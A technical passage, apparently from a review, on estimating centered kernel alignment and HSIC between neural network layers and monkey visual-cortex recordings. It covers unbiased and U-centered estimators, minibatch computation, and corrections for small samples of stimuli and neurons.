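This is the estimator of Song and colleagues, as expanding B_ij in the sum shows. The terms of B_ij that depend only on i, only on j or on neither vanish because each row and column of A sums to zero. This leaves the sum of A_ij L_ij over i ≠ j. Expanding A_ij then gives a - 2b/(n - 2) + c/((n - 1)(n - 2)), which is the bracket in their formula.

This form writes the estimator as a dot product between two adjusted matrices. Székely and Rizzo proved that such matrices form a Hilbert space, a vector space in which lengths and angles behave as they do in ordinary geometry. The unbiased HSIC of a system with itself is therefore a sum of squares, so it is never negative. CKA is still the cosine of an angle, although it can now fall below zero. According to Murphy and colleagues, the U-centered form is also more numerically stable, and Kornblith and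 colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper.

Székely and Rizzo also proved that adding a constant to every off-diagonal entry leaves the U-centered matrix unchanged. Ordinary centering lacks this property when the diagonal stays at zero. If every pair of different examples is equally similar, a system has no structure for another system to share, and U-centering gives a matrix of zeros.

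### A check with five examples

Two very wide, unrelated layers have Gram matrices close to multiples of the identity, so K = L = I is a natural test case. With n = 5, centering either matrix gives H, which has 0.8 on the diagonal and -0.2 elsewhere. Its squared entries sum to 4, of which the diagonal contributes 3.2, and its trace is 4.

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in HSIC | 4 / 4² | 0.25 |
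| Song and colleagues | K0 and L0 contain only zeros | 0 |
| Centered matrices | (4 - (5/3) × 3.2 + 16/12) / 10 | 0 |
| U-centering | A and B contain only zeros | 0 |

The test also catches two likely programming errors. Applying the U-centering formula to I without first setting its diagonal to zero gives off-diagonal entries of -0.25 and an estimate of 0.125. Applying ordinary centering to I, deleting the diagonal and averaging the products over the 20 remaining entries gives 0.04. The second is not a correct estimate of HSIC, but some researchers deliberately use a similar method.

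### The modified RV coefficient

When Smilde and colleagues found that the RV coefficient was high for almost any pair of wide data sets, they proposed a modified version, often called RV2. It removes the diagonals from the Gram matrices XX' and YY' and takes the cosine of the angle between what is left:

RV2 = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ), with all sums over i ≠ j.

Murphy and colleagues compared RV2 with plug-in and debiased CKA on random numbers. They fixed one matrix of 1,024 examples and 1,024 features, and varied the number of features in a second matrix from 10 to 250,000. Plug-in CKA rose with the number of features, while RV2 and debiased CKA stayed near zero. Murphy and colleagues preferred debiased CKA for the rest of their work because it applies to any kernel, whereas they describe RV2 as limited to the linear case.

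RV2 also differs in a way that their test was too large to reveal. It keeps the sum a from the formula of Song and colleagues but omits b and c. If the features have been centered, RV2 therefore keeps a fraction 1/n of the average plug-in numerator, the part that comes from the slightly negative off-diagonal entries.

For p independent Gaussian features, an off-diagonal entry has a mean of about -p/n and a variance of about p. If two unrelated systems have the same width, the shared mean contributes about p² to the numerator of RV2, and the denominator is about n²p + p². The average score is therefore roughly

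RV2 ≈ p / (n² + p).

The corresponding expression for plug-in CKA has n instead of n², so RV2 fails only with far more features. The table gives the average scores between two unrelated systems with 10,000 independent features each.

| Examples | Plug-in CKA | RV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Unbiased HSIC averages zero in every row. In Murphy and colleagues' test, the same reasoning gives an RV2 of about 0.01 even with 250,000 features in the second matrix, which is too small to notice. Their statement that removing the diagonal eliminates the dependence on width is therefore a good approximation for 1,024 examples but not for 20. When features are correlated, effective dimension again replaces the number of features. No realistic representation has an effective dimension near n² for 720 stimuli, which is about 518,000, but with 20 stimuli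 an effective dimension of 100 is enough to give unrelated systems an average RV2 of about 0.2.

Skipping the centering step does not fix RV2, because RV2 then responds to the features' means. Many network units never produce negative activity, so their means are positive and every pair of examples has a positive dot product. Two unrelated systems with 1,000 independent features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, would have an RV2 above 0.99. The terms in b and c prevent these errors in unbiased HSIC, whether or not the features are centered.

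### Negative estimates and scatter

Population HSIC and its plug-in estimate are never negative. An unbiased estimate must average zero when the two systems are independent, so it must be negative in some samples to offset positive values in others.

For unrelated systems, negative estimates are more common than positive ones. In the first section's example with two unrelated features of value +1 or -1, two of the six possible orders gave a plug-in CKA of 1 and four gave 0. The unbiased HSIC is 2.67 for those two orders and -1.33 for the other four, so it averages zero over all six. In large samples with one feature in each system, the estimate is negative whenever the sample correlation is smaller in size than about 1/√n, which happens about 68% of the time when the features are unrelated. Monroy-Castillo, Jácome and Cao (2024), in *Improved distance correlation estimation*, simulated the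 corresponding estimator of squared distance covariance and found that about 60% of the estimates for independent variables were negative.

Negative estimates are more awkward for distance correlation than for CKA. Distance correlation is a square root, so a negative estimate of its square leaves it undefined. Some software packages return the squared quantity instead, while others take the root of the absolute value and restore the sign. CKA takes no root of its numerator, so it can still be calculated when the numerator is negative.

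Replacing a negative estimate with zero because it looks like an error brings the bias back. In the six-order example, setting the negative values to zero raises the average from 0 to 0.89, and taking absolute values raises it to 1.78. Both are more biased than the plug-in estimator, which averages 0.59. Researchers should keep negative estimates as they are, particularly if they will later average them over participants or batches of data.

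Removing the bias can increase the variance. In the same example, the expected squared error is 3.6 for the unbiased estimate and 1.1 for the plug-in estimate, which is biased but varies less. Monroy-Castillo and colleagues found that neither of their two estimators was consistently more accurate. They proposed a weighted average of the two, with the weight chosen to minimize the expected squared error. The best weight depends on the unknown bias and variance of both estimators, so they approximated it by repeatedly resampling the data.

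Four examples and one feature are an extreme case, and the comparison reverses for wide representations. For unrelated systems, the n(n - 1)/2 pairs of different examples contribute uncorrelated products with mean zero, so the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate is about

(√2 / n) · √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) ),

where the HSIC values are those of the population. With 100 examples, this is 1.4% of the quantity by which CKA divides. The plug-in estimate for 1,000 independent features per system is too high by about ten times that quantity, so a small amount of scatter replaces an enormous bias.

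When the two systems do share structure, the scatter shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Szabó and Kalinke (2024) showed in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation* that no estimator can improve on this rate in general.

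## Debiased CKA on a whole dataset and in minibatches

Debiased CKA uses unbiased HSIC, written uHSIC below, in all three places where HSIC appears in the CKA formula:

debiased CKA(K, L) = uHSIC(K, L) / √( uHSIC(K, K) · uHSIC(L, L) )

Self-pairs inflate the denominator as well as the numerator, so correcting only one of them would leave a large error. Each uHSIC value contains the same factor, 1/(n(n - 3)), which cancels. If A and B are the U-centered versions of the two Gram matrices, then

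debiased CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √( Σ A_ij² · Σ B_ij² ).

Chun and colleagues describe this as the version of CKA in current use in both deep learning and neuroscience.

### Range and negative scores

The second formula is the cosine of the angle between A and B, so debiased CKA lies between -1 and 1. It equals 1 when A is a positive multiple of B, for example when two systems differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

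In the four-input example from the first section, the uHSIC between the systems is 1/3. The uHSIC of X with itself is 8/3 and that of Y with itself is 1/6, so debiased CKA is (1/3)/√(8/18) = 0.5, the same as plug-in CKA. When the inputs of one system are reordered, 16 of the 24 possible orders give a debiased score of 0.5 and the other eight give -1, so the average is exactly zero. The plug-in scores were 0.5 and 0.4, with an average of 0.47.

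Debiased CKA averages zero over all reorderings of one representation's examples, because unbiased HSIC also averages zero over them and reordering leaves the denominator unchanged. Its random-pairing baseline is therefore zero for any data, width and effective dimension, provided that the score is defined.

A negative score means that pairs of examples with unusually high similarity in one system tend to have unusually low similarity in the other. It does not mean that the features are negatively correlated, because reversing the sign of every feature leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so a system and its sign-reversed copy score 1. Population CKA cannot be negative, so when the examples are a random sample, a negative score is sampling error around a value at or near zero. For unrelated systems, the standard deviation of the score is about √2/n, or 0.07 with 20 examples.

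Stimuli that a researcher chooses rather than samples can produce negative scores every time. Suppose an experiment crosses two properties, such as animal/object and left/right, with equal numbers of stimuli in each combination. One system's only feature follows the first property, and the other system's only feature follows the second. The sample correlation between the features is exactly zero, and debiased CKA is -1/(n - 2), or about -0.06 with 20 stimuli. The score is negative because the correction subtracts the similarity expected from small accidental correlations between unrelated features, which the balanced design prevents.

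### Undefined and unstable scores

Debiased CKA is undefined when A or B contains only zeros. This happens when K_ij = c_i + c_j for every pair of different examples, where c_i is a single number for example i. A layer that responds identically to all examples meets this condition, as does a layer in which each unit responds to at most one example, because every off-diagonal entry of its Gram matrix is zero. An RBF kernel with a very narrow bandwidth makes the off-diagonal entries nearly zero for any layer. With only three examples, A is always zero.

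Plug-in CKA can be 1 in some of these cases, for example when both Gram matrices are multiples of the identity. The data then contain no information about which examples resemble each other, so an undefined result is more accurate than a score of 1.

In floating-point arithmetic, a denominator that should be zero often comes out as a tiny number, and the debiased CKA score can then take almost any value. Code can guard against this by dividing uHSIC(K, K) by the plug-in HSIC of the same matrix and flagging the score if the result is close to rounding error.

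A score can also be unstable when the denominator is well above rounding error. In the four-input example, the correction reduces the HSIC of Y with itself from 11.1 to 0.17, so the score depends on the 1.5% that remains. The correction removes a similar share in wide layers. With 20 examples and 10,000 independent features, self-pairs account for about 99.8% of the plug-in value. The remainder is an average over only 190 pairs of different examples, and its standard deviation is about 10% of its mean.

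### Why a small bias remains

The average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose a is an unbiased estimate of a quantity whose true value is 1, and a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. CKA divides by the square root of such estimates. Here 1/√a is either 1.41 or 0.82, which averages to 1.12 instead of the correct value of 1. Unbiased estimates in the denominator can therefore make the ratio too high on average. Errors in the numerator may offset this, since a sample with unusually strong activity raises all three HSIC values together.

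Chun and colleagues combined these effects in one approximation. Let x, a and b be the estimates of the numerator and the two denominator terms. Let v_a be the variance of a divided by its squared mean, and let r_xa be the covariance of x and a divided by the product of their means, with the other symbols defined in the same way. If all three estimates are unbiased and population CKA is not zero, the bias of the ratio, as a fraction of population CKA, is about

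(3/8)(v_a + v_b) + (1/4) r_ab - (1/2)(r_xa + r_xb).

For two systems with one Gaussian feature each and population CKA c, the terms v_a, v_b, r_xa and r_xb are each about 8/n, and r_ab is about 8c/n. Substituting them and multiplying by c gives

bias of debiased CKA ≈ -2c(1 - c)/n.

With c = 0.5 and 100 examples, debiased CKA averages about 0.495. Adding independent features reduces the remaining bias. In the shared-signal model used earlier for the plug-in estimate, with 1,000 features per system, c = 0.5 and 100 examples, the same approximation gives a bias of about -0.00004, while the plug-in estimate is too high by 0.45.

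The bias is exactly zero in two cases. If the systems are independent, every pairing of their examples is equally likely, and debiased CKA averages zero over the pairings. If they differ only by rotation and scale, the score is 1 in every sample.

Chun and colleagues also showed that averaging over repeated experiments reduces the remaining bias. If N independent trials each use new inputs and new neurons, a researcher can average each HSIC value over the trials before taking the ratio. The variances and covariances in the approximation then fall as 1/N, and so does the bias. They derived this for their own estimator, which also corrects for recording only some of the neurons. The same reasoning applies to debiased CKA when the features are fixed, because all three uHSIC values are then unbiased.

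They tested the effect on synthetic data with Gaussian inputs, neurons that each responded to a random weighted sum of the input values, and a true CKA of 1. In a typical setting, they sampled 200 inputs and 200 neurons from a 300-dimensional source. Scores from a single trial almost completely overlapped with scores computed from HSIC values averaged over 500 trials. The two differed only for their own estimator with very few neurons. They reported the same pattern in monkey recordings. Most of the correction's benefit therefore comes from removing the bias of the HSIC values, and averaging them before taking the ratio adds little.

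HSIC depends on the units of measurement, so laboratories must put their data on a common scale before pooling HSIC values across experiments. Otherwise, a laboratory whose equipment records larger voltages would dominate the average. The trials must also be independent for the bias to fall as 1/N. Chun and colleagues suggest that M repeated recordings of the same neurons give M(M - 1)/2 pairs, or 435 from 30 recordings. These pairs share recordings and images, so they reduce the bias by less than 435 independent trials would.

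### No estimator of CKA is exactly unbiased

A better formula cannot remove the remaining bias for every data source. Xiong and colleagues proved this with a simple family of systems. In the first system, every feature follows the same response pattern. In the second, each feature follows that pattern with probability q and an uncorrelated pattern otherwise. With unlimited inputs and features, CKA is

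q / √(2q² - 2q + 1).

The only information a sample contains about q is the number of recorded features that follow the shared pattern. This number has a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in q. CKA is not a polynomial in q, so no estimator of it is unbiased over any range of q.

This proof treats the features as a random sample, but a similar argument works when the features are fixed and only the examples vary. Suppose the single feature of X is +1 or -1 with equal probability. The single feature of Y has the same value as X for most inputs and twice that value for a fraction q of them. Then X has variance 1, Y has variance 1 + 3q, and their covariance is 1 + q, so

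population CKA = (1 + q)² / (1 + 3q).

The probability of any sample of n examples is a product of n factors, each equal to q/2 or (1 - q)/2. The expected value of any estimator is therefore a polynomial in q, but population CKA is not. If population CKA were a polynomial, multiplying it by 1 + 3q would give (1 + q)². At q = -1/3 the product is 0, but (1 + q)² is 4/9.

Both proofs show that no estimator is unbiased for every source, but they do not limit how small the bias can be. With fixed features, debiased CKA usually has a bias far smaller than its scatter.

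Researchers who need an exactly unbiased estimate can drop the normalization. Xiong and colleagues study the squared centered kernel distance, HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) - 2 HSIC(K, L). Because it has no ratio, unbiased estimates of the three terms give an unbiased total. However, doubling the activity of one system changes the distance, and Xiong and colleagues do not present it as a general replacement for CKA.

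### Computing debiased CKA in minibatches

A layer with 16 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 16,384 features. Storing its activity for 10,000 images in single precision takes about 655 megabytes, and a layer ten times wider takes 6.6 gigabytes. A study that compares every pair of layers in a deep network may need a hundred or more such matrices. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by estimating CKA from small batches of examples:

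1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into batches of n, with no example in more than one batch.
2. Run one batch through both networks and compute the two n by n Gram matrices.
3. Compute uHSIC(K, L), uHSIC(K, K) and uHSIC(L, L) for the batch.
4. Add the three values to three running totals, then discard the activity and the Gram matrices.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining batches. For another pass over the data, shuffle again and continue with the same totals.
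6. Divide each total by the number of batches and compute the CKA ratio once from the three averages.

For 100 layers, the procedure stores 5,050 running totals, one for each pair of layers, including each layer paired with itself. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and ten passes over the test set. A test set of 10,000 images gives 39 full batches with 16 images left over. The simplest option is to drop the remainder in each pass, because those 16 images would otherwise count as much as a full batch in the average.

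Nguyen and colleagues proved that the average uHSIC from random batches converges to the uHSIC of the full dataset as the number of passes grows. The proof uses the fact that uHSIC is an average over all groups of four different examples. A batch's uHSIC averages over only the groups inside that batch. Because the batches are random, every group of four in the dataset is equally likely to fall inside a given batch, so the expected result of a single pass already equals the full-dataset value. Averaging over more passes reduces the variation caused by the choice of batches.

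The three averages converge separately, so their ratio converges to the debiased CKA of the full dataset whenever that score is defined. This limit is only an estimate of population CKA, and extra passes over a dataset of 10,000 images cannot remove the error that comes from having only those images.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their procedure as equivalent to the bagging block HSIC approach of Yamada and colleagues (2018). That approach computes HSIC within random groups of examples, called blocks. Bagging means repeating this with new random blocks and averaging the results.

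The proof depends on random batches, but many datasets are sorted by class. Suppose each system has a single feature, equal to +2 for one class and -2 for the other, plus independent noise of variance 1. The correlation between the systems is 4/5, so population CKA is 0.64. If every batch contains images from only one class, the class difference never appears within a batch, and the average uHSIC between the systems is zero. Minibatch CKA is then near 0 instead of 0.64, no matter how many passes the researcher makes over the same sorted batches.

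An example's representation must also not depend on the other examples in its batch, so networks with batch normalization should run in evaluation mode, which uses stored averages instead of those of the current batch.

### Plug-in estimates in minibatches

Using plug-in HSIC in the same procedure would reintroduce the full small-sample bias. The table applies the Gaussian formulas from the section on plug-in bias to two layers with 2,048 independent features each.

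| Examples per batch | Plug-in CKA, unrelated layers | Plug-in CKA, population CKA 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Averaging biased CKA over more batches does not reduce the bias, because every batch has the same bias. Dividing 10,000 images into 39 batches of 256 gives an average of 0.89 for unrelated layers, compared with 0.17 from the same images in a single batch. With batches of 256, the average for layers with a population CKA of 0.5 is only 0.05 higher than for unrelated layers. Debiased CKA averages almost exactly 0 for unrelated layers and 0.5 for layers with a population CKA of 0.5 in every row.

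Nguyen and colleagues chose the unbiased estimator so that the value of CKA would not depend on the batch size. The expected uHSIC values do not depend on it at all, but the final ratio still does slightly, because of the small bias described above.

### One ratio at the end

Computing debiased CKA in each batch and averaging the scores is simpler, but the average has the same ratio bias as a single batch, however many batches are used. For one Gaussian feature per system and a population CKA of 0.5, batches of 16 give an average that is too low by roughly 0.03. Averaging the HSIC values over 625 such batches before taking one ratio reduces the bias to about 0.00005, close to that of a single calculation on all 10,000 examples.

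One-feature systems are a useful worst case because some real layers come close to them. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks that are large relative to their training data develop long runs of layers with nearly identical representations. In these layers, the first principal component explains most of the variance. Taking one ratio at the end keeps the bias negligible even for these layers.

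Averaging the batch scores also fails when a representation is sparse. Suppose a unit responds with the same strength to one image in a thousand and not at all to the rest. About 97% of batches of 256 contain at most one image that activates it. In each of those batches the uHSIC of the unit with itself is zero, so the batch score is undefined. A program that skips undefined scores would base its result on the other 3%. The running totals include these zeros, which are valid estimates, and dropping them would make the average HSIC too high.

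### Batch size, passes and scatter

Batching omits comparisons between examples in different batches. One pass over m examples in batches of n covers (n - 1)/(m - 1) of all pairs. For unrelated systems, this raises the variance of the score from about 2/m² to about 2/(nm). With k random passes, the excess over 2/m² shrinks by a factor of k. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 examples, and the memory column gives the size of one Gram matrix in double precision.

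| Batch size | Gram matrix | Pairs covered in one pass | Standard deviation, one pass | Standard deviation, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 kB | 0.3% | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| 256 | 0.5 MB | 2.6% | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| 1,024 | 8 MB | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 800 MB | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

All these values are small enough for most uses. When two systems share structure, CKA estimates also scatter because some images are more typical than others. Batching hardly changes this, since every image still appears once in each pass. For one Gaussian feature per system and population CKA 0.5, this scatter is about 0.007 with 10,000 images, much larger than anything batching adds.

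Increasing the batch size usually uses computing time better than adding passes. Ten passes with batches of 256 compare each image with about 2,550 others, but both networks must process every image ten times unless the researcher saves the activity. One pass with batches of 2,560 makes about the same number of comparisons and processes each image once. The larger batches need more memory, because the program must hold the activity of 2,560 images for every layer being compared.

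For a linear kernel and a few narrow layers, a program can compute uHSIC in batches without losing any pairs of examples. The centered form of uHSIC does not need the Gram matrices, so one pass can find the feature means and another can add up X'Y and the sums over examples batch by batch. X'Y takes about 34 megabytes for two layers with 2,048 features and 2.1 gigabytes for two layers with 16,384 features. A heatmap of 100 layers of the larger size needs such a matrix for every pair of layers, so the minibatch estimate is the practical choice there.

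The standard deviations in the table are for unrelated systems and do not apply to every comparison. Xiong and colleagues varied the numbers of inputs and features for random networks, trained networks and monkey recordings. The variance of HSIC was roughly proportional to 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of features). The variance of CKA changed irregularly from one setting to another, so a formula derived for one pair of systems may not give the right error bar for another.

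### A check with shuffled pairs

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* applied debiased CKA to the last hidden layers of three pretrained image classifiers. These layers have 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 1,024 in DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. The main analysis used 25,000 images and Gram matrices of the full dataset. It compared each network with copies whose units had been rescaled by random factors without changing the network's output. Over 50 random rescalings, the mean debiased CKA was 0.91 for ResNet-152, 0.90 for DenseNet-121 and 0.94 for GoogLeNet. Scores below 1 are expected here because CKA is sensitive to unequal rescaling of features, so they are not estimation errors.

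As a control, the paper shuffled the pairing of examples between the two representations. Debiased CKA was 0.00002 for ResNet-152, 0.00026 for DenseNet-121 and 0.00054 for GoogLeNet. The paper's methods description cites these values alongside the 25,000-image analysis, but the controls used a separate 2,048 inputs. With that many inputs, the expected standard deviation for unrelated systems is √2/2,048, or 0.0007, so all three scores are consistent with zero. Plug-in CKA would average 0.5 for two layers with 2,048 independent features each and 0.33 for two layers with 1,024 each, although correlations among real units lower both figures.

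The control is good evidence that the code computes unbiased HSIC correctly. It is little help in judging the accuracy of the paper's other scores, because debiased CKA averages zero over shuffles for any data. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the shuffled scores.

Comparing the same networks with randomly initialized, untrained versions gave debiased CKA between 0.01 and 0.06. Comparing pairs of different trained networks, some of unequal width, gave 0.36 to 0.54. In a separate test with the same shared signal, a pair of unequal width scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a pair of equal width on debiased CKA and three other measures. The size of this gap depended on how the paper constructed the test, but its direction did not. Correcting for a limited number of examples therefore does not make scores fully comparable across widths.

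## When the features are also a sample

When comparing two layers of an image classifier, a researcher can record every unit, so each data matrix holds the whole representation. An electrode array in a monkey's visual cortex records only a small fraction of the neurons, and a slightly different placement would record others. The recorded neurons are a sample, just as the stimuli are, and the quantity to estimate is the CKA between the full neural populations over all stimuli. Debiased CKA corrects for the limited number of stimuli but not for the limited number of neurons. With few neurons, it is too low on average and can be close to zero even for two populations that match perfectly.

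### Pairs of a neuron with itself

With a linear kernel, HSIC is a sum of squared covariances between features. In the numerator of CKA, each pair joins a neuron from one system to a neuron from the other, and a random sample of pairs gives the right average. In the denominator, both neurons come from the same recording, so in a recording of Q neurons, Q of the Q² pairs join a neuron to itself. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually much larger than its covariance with another neuron. Unbiased HSIC removes the pairs that join a stimulus to itself but keeps the pairs that join a neuron to itself, which makes the denominator too large.

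A short calculation gives the size of the error. Suppose every neuron has variance 1, and let h be the average squared covariance between two different neurons in the population. Dividing each Gram matrix by its number of neurons turns HSIC into an average over pairs and leaves CKA unchanged. The HSIC of the full population with itself is then h, and its effective dimension is g = 1/h. In the recording, a fraction 1/Q of the pairs contribute 1 and the rest contribute h on average, so the estimate averages

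1/Q + (1 - 1/Q)h = h(1 + (g - 1)/Q).

Each system contributes the square root of such a term to the denominator. Chun and colleagues derived the resulting approximation,

average debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (g_a - 1)/Q_a)(1 + (g_b - 1)/Q_b) ),

where the subscripts a and b mark the two systems. The table applies it to two perfectly aligned populations with the same effective dimension and the same number of recorded neurons.

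| Neurons recorded per system | Effective dimension 10 | Effective dimension 100 | Effective dimension 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

All these scores should be 1. If one system is a network layer whose units are all recorded, only the brain's factor applies, and the middle entry rises from 0.50 to 0.71.

The approximation ignores the scatter of the HSIC estimates and assumes that the neurons have equal variances. Unequal variances make the error larger. If half the neurons never respond and the rest respond equally strongly, g in the formula doubles and the middle entry falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

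The factor does not depend on how well the systems align. When several fully recorded models are compared with the same recording, their scores all fall by the same proportion, so their order is correct on average. Comparisons between brain regions are less safe. Suppose a network layer has a true CKA of 0.5 with a region of effective dimension 10 and 0.6 with a region of effective dimension 100. With 100 neurons from each region, the scores average about 0.48 and 0.43, so the region that matches the layer better gets the lower score.

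Murphy and colleagues concluded from their test with random matrices that debiasing CKA removes its sensitivity to the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues reply that this conclusion holds only when the true CKA is zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

### An estimator for both kinds of sampling

The remedy is the same as for stimuli: leave out the pairs that match a thing with itself. Chun and colleagues compute the unbiased HSIC of a system with itself as an average over pairs of different neurons,

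corrected HSIC(K, K) = [ uHSIC(K, K) - Σ uHSIC(K_j, K_j) ] / ( Q(Q - 1) ),

where K is the Gram matrix of all the recorded neurons, K_j is the Gram matrix of neuron j alone, and the sum runs over the neurons. The numerator of CKA stays as it was, apart from division by Q_a·Q_b, if the two systems have no neurons in common. If they do, as when a researcher compares two recordings of the same neurons, the same-neuron pairs come out of the numerator too.

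Averaging over pairs of different features removes the bias of each HSIC value, but the corrected HSIC of a system with itself can be negative, while the unbiased HSIC can't. In the four-input example from the first section, the second system has two features, and its unbiased HSIC with itself is 1/6. The two features alone contribute 8/3 and 3/2. Subtracting them leaves -4, and dividing by 2 × 1 gives -2, so the square root in the denominator does not exist. Two features are an extreme case, but the same problem can occur with a small recording from a population with a high effective dimension.

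Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on the synthetic data described in the previous section, for which the true CKA is 1. They varied the number of stimuli, the number of neurons and the input dimension, which in this setup equals the effective dimension. With 200 stimuli, 200 neurons and 300 dimensions, their formulas predict about 0.40 for debiased CKA and about 0.62 for plug-in CKA. The plug-in score is closer to the truth only because its upward error from the stimuli partly cancels its downward error from the neurons. The new estimator gave a value near 1 even with small samples of neurons.

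### Recordings from V1, V4 and IT

Chun and colleagues analyzed recordings from three areas of the monkey visual cortex. These were V1, the first cortical area to receive visual input, V4, an intermediate area, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to the identity of objects. In their first experiment, they split the electrodes in one region of one animal into two separate sets and compared the sets using 2,000 images. Both sets sample the same population, so the true CKA is 1. Plug-in and debiased CKA were nearly equal, because 2,000 images leave little stimulus bias to correct, and both fell well below 1 by an amount that depended on the number of electrodes. The new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes.

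They then compared the same region in the two animals. The corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT, and it changed little with the number of electrodes. They used these values as a baseline for comparing two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with the recordings on 1,000 images. Every estimator matched early layers to V1 and late layers to IT, with higher scores for V1. The corrected scores between animals also fell by a similar factor from V1 to IT, so the networks were about as close to the monkeys in all three regions as the monkeys were to each other. The estimators gave similar results for V1 but differed widely for V4 and IT, where the plug-in and debiased scores were still changing when the analysis used every available electrode.

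The bias can also produce a false finding. In another experiment, Chun and colleagues compared the responses of one set of neurons to two categories of object. They treated the neurons as examples and the images as features, so the small number of images per category causes the bias. A low CKA would mean that the region represents the two categories differently. Debiased CKA was low for some pairs of categories even in V1, which would suggest that V1 separates objects by meaning, but the corrected score was near 1 for every pair there. In IT, debiased CKA also showed pairs of artificial objects as separate, but the corrected score for these pairs was near 1.

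These results depend on treating the electrodes as random draws from a region. The split within one animal tests how well the estimator recovers the population that the array can reach, which may differ from the whole region. For example, if the two animals' arrays cover different parts of the visual field, the score of 0.6 for V1 partly reflects their placement.

Noise can also bias the score. Noise that is independent between neurons drops out of the corrected denominator, because it adds only to each neuron's covariance with itself. Noise that neurons share raises the denominator of a comparison between two animals but not the numerator, which lowers the score. Xiong and colleagues showed that recording two presentations of each stimulus is necessary and sufficient to remove this bias, since the estimate can then skip every pair of responses from the same system, stimulus and presentation.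 They note that many large data sets, including the one used here, rely on as little as one presentation per image, although the bias may be negligible if the shared noise is weak.

### When the correction answers a different question

The correction for sampled features suits an electrode recording when the researcher wants to know about the neurons that the array missed. It doesn't suit a layer whose units are all recorded, because there is no larger population to estimate. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and a second layer is a rotated copy of it. Their true CKA is 1, and so is their debiased CKA. But the corrected HSIC of each layer with itself averages zero, because different units have no covariance, so the corrected score is undefined or takes an arbitrary value. The estimator would be right if the 1,000 units were a sample from a much larger population,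 because they would then contain almost no information about that population's geometry.

A functional MRI scan covers every voxel in a region, but each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. There is no clear justification for treating voxels as either a random sample of neurons or the complete representation.

In a comparison of existing corrections, Gröger and colleagues object that the estimator of Chun and colleagues removes bias without preserving an upper limit such as 1 for perfect alignment. The rotated layer shows that they are right. They also make this objection to debiased CKA, but there it is mistaken because debiased CKA cannot exceed 1. They note in their table that neither correction accounts for a search over many layers.

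The missing limit matters most when the true similarity is low. The correction in effect multiplies both the debiased score and its scatter by the inverse of the factor in the approximation. With 100 stimuli, the debiased score of two unrelated systems has a standard deviation of about 0.014. If each system has 20 recorded neurons and an effective dimension of 1,000, the correction multiplies that standard deviation by 51, to about 0.7. A corrected score of 0.7 from such recordings would be no evidence of similarity. Averaging HSIC values over independent recordings reduces the scatter, but the correction is unreliable with a single small recording.

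### Which directions a few neurons resolve

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the same underestimate through the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, which are the main patterns of variation across the stimuli. CKA is a weighted sum of the squared overlaps between one system's eigenvectors and the other's, with weights set by the eigenvalues. A small sample of neurons estimates the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues fairly well. Those with small eigenvalues mix with one another until they point in almost random directions, an effect called delocalization, and their overlaps with the other system's eigenvectors shrink.

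Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large random matrices, predicts how much each eigenvector mixes. The simplest case is a Gram matrix with one large eigenvalue and the rest equal to 1. If the large eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the ratio of stimuli to neurons, the sample eigenvector keeps a substantial overlap with the true one. Below the threshold, the overlap is no larger than chance.

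Kang and colleagues reverse this prediction to estimate the true CKA in three steps:

1. Assume that the eigenvalues of the full population follow a power law, and find the rate of decay that best explains the eigenvalues of the recording.
2. Use the theory to compute how far each sample eigenvector mixes with the true ones.
3. Search for the true overlaps, each between 0 and 1, that would best reproduce the observed overlaps after this mixing.

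In synthetic data with a true CKA of 1, the estimate was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. When several models were compared with recordings from V2, the area after V1, using 20 of the 103 available neurons, the inferred similarity was consistently higher than the raw score. This is the expected direction, but the true value for these data is unknown, so the result does not confirm the size of the correction.

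A conference abstract with the same title, *Spectral analysis of representational similarity with limited neurons*, compares the responses of 168 macaque IT neurons to 3,200 images with the last convolutional layer of WideResNet50, an image classifier. The theory closely predicted the raw CKA. The corrected estimate was fairly consistent across numbers of neurons and images, though more variable than the raw score. With the number of neurons fixed, adding images lowered the raw CKA. This fits the factor of Chun and colleagues, which predicts a larger loss when the effective dimension is higher, as it usually is for a larger set of images.

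Kang and colleagues also constructed a case in which sampling reverses a ranking. One model shares the three strongest eigenvectors of a simulated brain, and the other shares the next three and has the higher true similarity. With 200 stimuli and 30 neurons, the weaker eigenvectors mix more, so the first model scores higher. They showed this for canonical correlation analysis restricted to the top ten components, which weights those components equally. Linear CKA should not reverse rankings this way on average, because its numerator is unbiased and the brain's term in the denominator is the same for both models. They report that some models in the V2 data had lower raw scores but higher inferred scores. For CKA, such reversals probably come from noise in a 20-neuron sample or from the inference itself.

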